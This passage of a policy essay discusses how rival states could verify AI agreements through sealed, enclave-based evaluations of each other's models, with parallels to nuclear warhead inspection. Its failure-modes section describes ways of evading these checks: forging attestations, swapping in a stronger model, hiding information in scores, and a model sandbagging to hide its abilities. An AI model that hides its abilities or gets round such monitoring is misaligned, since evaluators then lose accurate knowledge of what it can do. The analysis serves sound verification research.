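The figures used in political debate give this argument some support. The House Select Committee's earlier report on DeepSeek put the American lead at about three months, not the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Mahmood (2026), a witness before the same committee in April, cited Epoch AI's figure of a seven-month average lag and also called for decisive action. The two figures measure different things, but the second is more than double the first, and the warning that came with it was no milder.

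The size of the lead matters more directly to the proposal that prompted Qian's essay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China. If the public lag is 8 months, a six-month slowdown appears to leave a two-month lead. With the delays assumed earlier, though, there is about an 11% chance that the internal lead is less than six months, and China would then pull ahead during the slowdown. Some concern about what benchmarks miss is therefore reasonable, but a government cannot tell whether a new estimate should change its policy until it decides how large a lead it needs.

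## Inspection by agreement between rivals

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each government would want to check that the other was keeping its promise. Testing publicly released models would not be enough, because the most capable ones may be private. The European Union can order a developer to give access to its models, but neither the United States nor China has that power over the other, so an inspection would need both sides' consent. They would be more likely to consent if neither had to give away its secrets.

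### The double secret

The inspector wants to hide the test questions, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on the answers. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also reveal what the inspecting government knows, such as a software flaw it has found but not reported.

A model's owner wants to keep its weights secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that developers and governments increasingly treat weight security as a matter of national security.

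Until recently, either the company had to risk sending its model to the evaluator or the evaluator had to risk sending its questions to the company, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains. Anyone who tests a closed model through its interface takes the second risk.

### How a sealed evaluation works

The proposed solution is to run the test on a computer that neither side can look into. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a full procedure. Adapted to two rival states, it would work like this:

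1. The enclave starts from published software that both sides have checked.
2. It creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the public key and a measurement of the running software. Both sides check the signature and the measurement.
3. The owner encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it. The inspector does the same with the questions and the scoring program.
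4. The enclave runs the scoring program on the model and releases a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a second attestation, which links the result to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program. This goes into a public log.
6. When the owner puts the model into service, it loads the weights into another enclave. That enclave compares their fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer to a user then carries its own attestation.

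The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash of the whole file, usually 256 bits long. To pass off another file as the tested one, a cheat would need one with the same hash, and finding it would take about 2^256 attempts if the hash function is sound. Inspectors can therefore confirm that two files are identical without seeing either.

A quantized copy of a model has a different hash from the original, even if it behaves almost identically. Schnabl and colleagues therefore quantize the model inside an enclave, which attests that the copy came from the original. The hashes also need to cover the software that runs the model, including its system prompt and filters.

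### Trials from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a first trial with Anthropic and UK AISI. They used an Nvidia H100 enclave, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the questions came from a public biology dataset. The trial tested the software, but neither the model nor the questions were secret.

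Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without AI chips. They used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, quantized to four bits to fit in memory. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the unquantized model on a graphics processor.

The prototype was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens per second compared with 202 on the graphics processor. At that speed, a model would need about 16 days to write 2.5 million tokens, UK AISI's limit for one attempt at a short cyber task. The cost per token was about 48 times higher. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on AI chips to reduce that multiple to as little as five.

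The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had let outsiders test a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. According to OpenMined, Google could not see the model's responses either. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the hardware as an H100 enclave. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, supplied one set of private questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied the other, which was meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

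This is good evidence that the basic arrangement works between partners. But Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the tests used prompts about harmful content rather than long tasks for agents. The enclave was also in Google's own cloud, so Singapore relied on the encryption to keep its questions from Google. The two announcements claim that the secrets stayed hidden, but not that Google's customers get the same weights that the evaluators tested.

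### Ways a sealed evaluation could fail

An attestation can be trusted only if the signing key inside the chip stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that Nvidia did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and forged attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the host of an inspection would have.

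Each side must also trust the chip's maker. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. American officials would be at least as suspicious of a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makes of enclave, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. Suppose an American and a Chinese design each have an independent 10% chance of being compromised. A false result would go unnoticed only if both were compromised, a 1% chance, but the secrets would leak if either were, a 19% chance.

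An owner could also submit a weak model for inspection and use a stronger one. If its public service runs in enclaves, inspectors can check attestations on randomly chosen requests. When 1% of requests go to another model, 300 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests. A single mismatch proves the substitution, whereas comparing the service's outputs gives only statistical evidence. These checks cannot detect a model that only the owner's armed forces can use.

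To rule out an undeclared model, inspectors would have to account for the rival's chips. Scher and Thiergart propose checking what the chips are doing until too little unexplained chip time remains for a large training run. The earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations on 32,000 processors for 90 days, takes about 69 million processor-hours. A country with a million such processors has 8.76 billion processor-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of those hours to rule out such a run. They would first have to find the chips, and a developer could spread a secret run over many small sites.

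Results can also leak secrets. The scoring program handles the weights, so a dishonest inspector could write one that hides information about them in the scores. A whole-number percentage carries less than 7 bits, far too little to reveal a whole model the size of K3, which is about 12 trillion bits. But two scores could reveal a model's width, such as K3's 7,168, which takes only 13 bits. An owner could also exploit the scores by submitting many slightly different models to learn which answers earn marks. The two sides would therefore need to check the scoring program and limit the number of tests.

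Releasing only a score prevents the inspector from checking the transcripts for cheating. But if the inspector took the transcripts home, the owner might fear that the rival would use them for distillation.

Even if inspectors have the right model, it may be sandbagging. Retraining is the best-tested way to recover a hidden ability, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be complicated to specify in advance which code an enclave should accept for such open-ended work. As a simpler alternative, they suggest having inspectors work in a mutually trusted data centre. Even then, they think it may be impossible to prove that testers have found everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

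### What remains a design

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. One of their schemes combines special monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. They think detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices are much less likely, mainly for political reasons.

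The RAND-led study *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that one broken chip would not defeat the whole system. Some layers use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them. Others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attackers.

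| Part of the arrangement | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|
| Private questions put to a private model | Trial in 2026 with a small Gemini model and willing partners |
| Signed result tied to the model and the tests | Prototype in 2025 with an 8-billion-weight model |
| Proof that users get the tested model | Detailed protocol |
| Retraining of a rival state's model in an enclave | Proposal |
| Data centre that two rival states both trust | Proposal |
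| Accounting for a rival state's AI chips | Proposal |

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. A detailed measurement of the warhead's radiation would confirm this but could also reveal its design. An information barrier encloses the detector and its electronics so that the inspector sees only a green or red light.

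American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real plutonium weapon component. The system checked six properties, including whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material. It did not reveal the measured ratio.

The barrier raises the same suspicions as an enclave. The inspector may fear that a barrier supplied by the owner has a hidden switch that turns the light green, while the owner may fear that one supplied by the inspector has a hidden recorder. Britain and Norway, which began working on the problem together in 2007, designed a barrier jointly to address these fears. The two sides can also build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

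*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to inspect a warhead without recording secret information about it. The owner loads each detector with a hidden count before placing it behind the warhead. If 300 neutrons should pass through a genuine warhead to a certain detector, the owner loads it with 700, so the total comes to 1,000. The owner sets every detector this way, so with a genuine warhead the inspector sees about 1,000 on each and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake that let 400 neutrons through to that first detector would bring its total to 1,100.

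An owner could cheat by loading the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a warhead known to be genuine, and chooses at random which of two loaded sets of detectors to use on each object. A cheating owner has a one-in-two chance of passing each round, and about a 3% chance of passing five. Researchers at Princeton demonstrated the measurement in 2016, using arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads.

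Inspecting a warhead differs from evaluating an AI model in three ways. The warhead's inspector has little to hide, because publishing the radiation test doesn't make it easier to pass. Publishing an AI test can. Inspectors can also tag and seal a warhead and watch it until its owner destroys it, but a model's owner can copy it in minutes. Finally, a model's test score, unlike a warhead's ratio of plutonium isotopes, depends on the tester's skill. A red or green light could show whether a model scored above 50% on a test, but not whether better elicitation would have doubled the score.

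The equipment differs too. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier for nuclear warhead inspections using the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. They chose it so that inspectors could check it thoroughly, since it has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100 AI chip.

Even the simpler nuclear problem has not led to routine inspections. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a scheme for verifying weapons material from 1996 to 2002, but neither country submitted any material for inspection under it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, let inspectors use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

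### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, which falls far short of inspection. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and that the Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China shortly before the September 2026 summit in Washington.

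At the summit, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to share. He thought a likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. The other government could learn something from such a report about what the agent could do, but only after an incident.

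Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to the subject of testing when he said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would share methods without giving each other access to their models. This could still be useful, because a sealed evaluation requires both sides to approve the test software. They could start by agreeing how to score a test on models that are already public.

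Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

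As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not announced any agreement to test each other's models. The two presidents are expected to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami. An exchange of access to released models would favour China, since American evaluators can already download K3 and GLM-5.3. Washington would probably want access to unreleased Chinese models in return, but could not be sure that Beijing had declared them all.
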